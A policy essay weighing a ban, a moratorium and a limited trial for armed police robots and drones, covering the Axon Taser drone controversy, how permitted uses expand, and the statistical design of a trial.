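The company shouldn't hold the only copy of the recordings. The Campus Guardian Angel draft would have the company give the school limited access to them and keep them for no more than three years, unless the law or a legal process required longer. In Texas, the time limit for a child's injury claim generally doesn't start until the child turns 18. A boy injured at 14 could still sue at 19, two years after the company had deleted the video.

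## Choosing between a ban, a moratorium and a limited trial

A good record helps an investigator after someone gets hurt, but a legislature or police chief has to decide earlier whether to allow armed machines. They can ban them, pause their use while someone studies the risks, or permit them for a narrow purpose, ideally in a trial that could show whether to continue. Supporters of all three options worry about many of the same harms. They disagree mainly about whether police would keep to the limits and how many people might die if police didn't have the machines.

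### The case for a ban

In 2021, EFF called for a flat ban that would cover remotely operated machines as well as autonomous ones, and tear gas as well as bullets. It argued, among other things, that an officer miles away knows less about the scene and may feel less empathy, that hackers could take control of the machine, and that armed robots would discourage people from protesting.

Its most distinctive argument is that police end up using technologies acquired for extreme cases in ordinary ones, and that taking a technology away from police is much harder than stopping them from buying it. One of its examples is the cell-site simulator, which imitates a phone tower to locate phones. It was developed for foreign battlefields and came to the United States in the name of fighting terrorism. Police later used it to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food.

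For this reason EFF would forbid armed robots even in a case like Dallas. It concedes that using one might at first look reasonable in rare circumstances, but doesn't believe they would stay rare. This position is coherent, but EFF doesn't estimate how many people police would shoot because they couldn't send a machine instead. If permission can be limited to rare cases, a ban sacrifices lives for little benefit.

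A ban's effect also depends on which machines and what kinds of force it covers. In June 2026 EFF argued that an effective ban must apply to both drones and robots, and must bar less-lethal force as well as deadly force. It also wants cities not to buy weaponized machines, and wants limits that stop multi-purpose machines from causing harm. San Francisco's rule falls short of this standard because it covers only deadly force. A New York City bill that Councilmember Jennifer Gutierrez planned to introduce in 2026 also falls short. According to CBS News, it would bar police from using armed robots, or using any robot in a way likely to injure someone, but would not apply to drones. North Dakota's law covers drones but not ground robots.

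The limit on buying may matter most, because a department that already owns an armed drone "for emergencies" can use it more widely just by changing its policy. A department without one would first need money, a contract and probably a public vote.

### The case for a moratorium

The Policing Project, a center at New York University School of Law, proposes a moratorium on police use of force by robot. While the moratorium lasted, police could not fit a robot with a weapon for use against a person, use any robot in a way reasonably likely to injure or kill, or use one to physically threaten someone. These restrictions would be very similar to EFF's ban.

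The Policing Project gives two reasons. The first is that oversight of police is weak and the law often shields them from liability, which makes armed robots unreasonably risky for now. The second is that researchers know too little about how such robots affect people. The moratorium could last until a task force had studied the subject. The task force might have six jobs:

- survey the armed drones and robots on the market and in development;
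- set criteria for safety, accuracy, accountability and data security;
- find out what the public thinks, especially where police are most likely to use the machines;
- identify the necessary safeguards and use-of-force standards;
- study the implications for long-term safety and existential risk;
- propose changes to the law, including an end to immunity for reckless or negligent injuries.

The Policing Project also warns supporters of armed robots that if a department improvises one and injures a bystander, the backlash could lead to police losing the robots they use for search and rescue.

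The two reasons for a moratorium, weak police accountability and the need for more research, imply different end dates. A task force could finish its research in a year or two, but it could only recommend changes to police immunity, which courts or legislators would have to make. A moratorium that ends with the task force's report may therefore end while police accountability is still weak. One that continues until accountability improves could last for decades. Legislators should decide at the outset what would have to change before the moratorium ends, such as the passage of a law making police and vendors liable for negligent injuries.

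A moratorium would also stop the robot-delivered tear gas that Newsom defended, but it could exempt that use when a person operates the robot and nobody else is in the building.

A moratorium prevents some of the research that is supposed to end it, because researchers can't study injuries in the field while the weapon is out of use. Staged exercises could still answer several other questions without anyone firing a real weapon. Researchers could compare remote operators with officers at the scene, count how often each group approves a false alert, and test whether calling the weapon "non-lethal" changes their decisions.

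### The case for permission with limits

Police and manufacturers usually defend armed machines by citing either an armed suspect barricaded in a building or an active shooter. DroneXL's *California Governor Vetoes Ban on Armed Police Drones* (2024) reports that Governor Newsom cited the barricaded suspect when he vetoed California's proposed ban, echoing arguments from police groups. In Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022), Rick Smith, the chief executive of Axon, said that the only viable response to a mass shooter today is "another person with a gun".

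Barricaded suspects are a much better place to start a limited trial than mass shootings. Police often have hours, know where the suspect is, and can usually move other people away. In a mass shooting, an operator has seconds to act in a crowded hallway, and such a shooting may never happen during the trial.

The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) quotes Axon's claim that police could likely have used a less-lethal drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. Axon also estimated that a better handheld Taser with a longer range could prevent around 40% of these shootings, and that the two together might prevent up to 72%. For a department that has the better Taser, the drone would then add about 32 percentage points, not 57. The lower figure is fairer because Axon's newest handheld model already reaches 45 feet. If that estimate is right,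 the drone would save over 300 lives a year in the United States. But Axon did not share its analysis with The Markup, and even in shootings where police could have used a drone, it might not have arrived or worked.

The main proposal in Congress for limited permission is a federal pilot program. Under a House bill, the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would review the use of "nonlethal" police drones against active shooters. Senator Jim Justice introduced a version with the same terms in April 2026, the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026*.

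The bill's definition of an active shooter is commendably strict. The person must be killing or trying to kill people, and must be likely to remain a threat unless someone uses force immediately. Its definition of a nonlethal drone is much looser. A drone qualifies if its maker designed its weapon to incapacitate people while minimizing deaths and permanent injuries, and intended the effects to be reversible. The bill reaffirms the existing federal ban on arming drones with "dangerous weapons", but a weapon could count as nonlethal even if it can readily cause serious injury and may meet the legal definition of a dangerous weapon.

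The pilot also wouldn't reveal much. The FAA would have to assess the drones' "efficacy" and the safety benefit of keeping officers farther from the shooter. But the bill doesn't require a comparison group, a count of injuries, a measure of total force, an outside evaluator or any rule for stopping. The FAA would have to start writing rules for approving the drones within 60 days of reporting to Congress, whatever the results.

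### Axon's Taser drone

Axon worked on a Taser drone for more than a year before the public heard of it. In 2021 it told its AI Ethics Board, a group of 12 outside academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials, that it planned a Taser module called ION for drones and robots. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of what happened next. The nine board members who later resigned helped write it, so it is not neutral, but it presents the case for the drone fairly.

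The board decided to consider only the most persuasive use, in which a drone could carry a Taser closer to an armed person than an officer could safely go. Tasers then had a range of 25 feet, so officers often couldn't get close enough to use one safely and might fire a gun instead. Several members ruled out using the drone on protesters or to patrol the border.

The board then designed the safest pilot it could and voted on that version. Officers would have to be at the scene and would normally need to see both the drone and the person. The Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with the rules. A human would have to decide on each use, so an operator couldn't instruct the machine in advance to fire at anyone holding a gun. The department would need approval from elected legislators and would have to publish video of each incident and a review of each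 use. Axon could disable the weapon if a customer misused it.

In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even this pilot. The four supporters pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and thought the safeguards were strong enough to justify a test in a few cities. The majority took that benefit seriously but doubted that the safeguards would work in practice, because the pilot was designed for an ideal police agency and the United States has about 18,000 agencies of very uneven quality. Axon could check a department before selling to it, but not every officer the department later hired. Friedman and colleagues cite a study that found that, in an average year, just under 1,100 officers working in Florida had previously been fired by a law enforcement agency.

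On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. It promised a working prototype in 2023 and a finished system in 2024. Axon acknowledged in the announcement that most of the board had advised against going ahead, but the board had never evaluated the drones for schools. Some members thought the idea impractical because body armor can stop Taser darts and a closed door can stop a drone, though Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors.

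Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board. On 6 June nine of the 12 members resigned, writing in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of its supporters resigned too. Axon halted the project the same day (Balsamo, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, Associated Press, 2022).

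Axon didn't give up the idea. In April 2023 it still saw "opportunities to explore" less-lethal robots, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground vehicles. An Axon executive leads the council that replaced the ethics board, and the old board's reports disappeared from the company's website. Axon told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale, and in June 2026 EFF still described the project as paused. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes its vision of a world where "bullets are obsolete", but this vision is not a plan to sell a particular product.

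### Relying on a company's restraint

Axon's pause has apparently lasted four years, but the company can resume the project whenever it likes. Axon went against its ethics board's vote within three weeks and stopped only after most of the board's members had publicly resigned.

One company's restraint doesn't bind its competitors. The board had discussed whether Axon would set a high standard by going first or draw less careful companies into the market. Mithril Defense entered the market while Axon's project was on hold. Its pilots fly school drones from Austin, which would have broken the board's rule that the operator must be at the scene.

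Skydio, one of the biggest suppliers of drones to American police, has also changed its position. Many people believed that it would stop the military from arming its drones. EFF reported in June 2026 that Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, had said on a podcast that the company had been wrong about this. Bry said it was "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban such uses. EFF takes this to mean that Skydio won't restrict what its customers do, which goes somewhat further than Bry did, because the question was about the military, not the police. Even so, a drone maker's chief executive can drop a safeguard in an interview, and this matters more now that companies such as Wrap sell weapon payloads for other manufacturers' drones.

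Bry has a point that engineers shouldn't decide these questions for everyone else, but that is a reason for elected officials to decide them. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop".

### Whether rules still work after police have the weapon

The case for limited permission assumes that police will follow the limits. The record with Tasers is fairly encouraging. Use fell sharply after the *Armstrong* ruling and after Chicago's 2012 retraining, and the Royal Holloway review found that local policy usually mattered. Police and Security News' *New NIJ Journal Article Focuses on Conducted Energy Device Policies* notes that research and court decisions led agencies to revisit their Taser policies, so rules can improve after police adopt a weapon.

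Friedman and colleagues object that agency policies "are not self-executing". They point out that most departments have rules for Tasers, yet officers have used the weapons on young children and people in handcuffs. Both views can be right, because Taser use fell where lawsuits or retraining backed up the rule. In the prison service's PAVA pilot, by contrast, the written rules were strict, but reviewers thought officers had broken them.

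A machine's software could enforce some rules by locking the weapon until a supervisor approves. The department shouldn't be able to remove that lock on its own.

### How a permitted purpose widens

A weapon's purpose can widen without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a city with ten barricade incidents a year buys an armed drone for them. The drone is idle for most of the year, though it is paid for and its operators are trained. Then police send it to a man with a knife in a parking lot, because that is clearly safer than sending an officer. A few months later, they send it to a man who is only threatening to find a knife. Each new use looks reasonable compared with the one before it, and no one ever has to justify the full change from the first use to the last.

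The use of unarmed police drones has already expanded in this way. Departments justified them by citing emergencies such as armed suspects and car crashes. EFF's *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (2026) cites an analysis that found Chula Vista's drones often answered low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health and loud music. Lipton and Hussain's *EFF to San Francisco Police* (2026) reports that police there have expanded drone use faster than their written policy, and in ways that evaded local and state oversight. Both accounts come from EFF, which opposes much of this surveillance.

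Weapons can spread to more users as well as more situations. When British police introduced Tasers in 2003, they gave them only to firearms officers. Within about five years, chief constables could issue them to other trained officers. PAVA spray spread through prisons in the same way.

Officials can describe a bill more broadly than it is written before it passes. The Senate bill covers only active shooters, but Senator Jim Justice's office describes it as being for "an active shooter or hostage event". A hostage-taker who isn't trying to kill anyone doesn't meet the bill's definition.

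Axon's ethics board had a good partial remedy, which was to prohibit every use that the policy didn't expressly permit. Legislators could strengthen this by requiring a new vote for each added purpose and an annual count of uses under each one. They would then learn within a year if, for example, half the uses of a drone approved for barricade situations were in parking lots.

### Designing a trial that could answer the question

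A trial should establish whether arming the machine leads to more force and more injuries overall. It could do this by flying the same drone on every shift and arming it on shifts picked at random. Comparing shifts with an armed drone to shifts with no drone would be misleading, because if the armed shifts went better, the camera and loudspeaker might be the reason.

In a limited trial, the same operators should work shifts with and without the machine. The City of London trial assigned shifts at random, but Friedman and colleagues point out that it did not randomize which officers carried the Tasers. If the more aggressive officers had signed up for Taser training first, force might have risen on their shifts because of the officers rather than the Tasers. This is a reason to treat even the trial's 23% figure with some caution.

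If the weapon is assigned to random shifts, officers who get used to relying on it may behave differently on the days without it. Assigning it to whole cities avoids this but requires enough cities. If two of four cities get the weapon, there are only six possible pairs, so even if the weapon had no effect, the two cities that got it would have the two best results one time in six. If four of eight cities get it, there are 70 possible groups, and the chance that those four would have the four best results falls to one in 70.

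A trial's main outcome should be all force used by everyone on the shift, including officers on the ground and threats with the weapon, because Taser discharges accounted for almost none of the increase in force in London. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 23% rise at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 330 incidents on unarmed shifts and 410 on armed ones. For a 10% rise, like Chicago's initial one, it would need about 1,650 and 1,800. The trial would have to be even larger if incidents cluster on certain nights.

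**Serious injuries.** A short trial without a serious injury is much less reassuring than it sounds. If each use has a probability *p* of causing one, the chance of seeing none in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the data can't rule out, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 300 uses:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Dividing three by the number of uses gives nearly the same answer once there are more than about 30.

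| Uses, none causing serious injury | Highest rate still compatible with the data |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 1% of uses caused serious injury, police who used the weapon 10,000 times a year across the country would seriously injure about 100 people. Deaths are harder to study. A trial would need about 2,400 uses without a death to rule out a death rate as high as one per 800 uses, the rough figure from Petersen and colleagues' data on existing weapons.

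The invented Chula Vista program described earlier had 45 uses a year, so it would need almost seven years to reach 300. Ten cities of that size could together reach 300 in eight months if they kept their records the same way.

The first row of the table matters most for school drones. A trial with no uses provides no evidence about harm per use, although a vendor could truthfully advertise "two years without an injury". It does provide some evidence about frequency, since two years without a use suggests that the true rate at those sites is below about 1.5 uses a year.

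A limited trial should record every injury, including those to bystanders and officers, and count dart punctures separately. When the wound doesn't reveal which weapon police used, a doctor who hasn't been told could grade its severity. Operators should also record the apparent ethnicity and age of everyone the drone confronts, not only those it shocks or sprays. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a disparity arose from where police sent the drone or from what they did when it arrived. One city will probably have too few uses to measure a disparity well, which is another reason for several cities to pool their data.

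An outside team, not the vendor or the police department, should analyze the trial. It should publish its methods before the first flight, have direct access to the raw video and logs, and be free to publish its findings without anyone's approval. Police can reasonably ask it to blur faces and withhold tactical details.

The rules for stopping a trial need to be set before it starts, because people who have spent two years on a project will find reasons to excuse a bad result. Any death, or any discharge that no human approved, should suspend the trial until outsiders have investigated. The trial could also end if two serious injuries occur in the first 100 uses. This rule would stop the trial 96% of the time if the true rate of serious injury is 5%, and 26% of the time if it is 1%. A city that considers 1% acceptable might therefore prefer to pause for a review after the second injury instead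 of ending the trial.

The people police use the weapon on can't consent to taking part in the trial, so an elected body should approve it in public. All but one member of Axon's board wanted legislators to authorize the pilot. The approval should also expire, and police should then give up the weapon unless the elected body votes to let them keep it.
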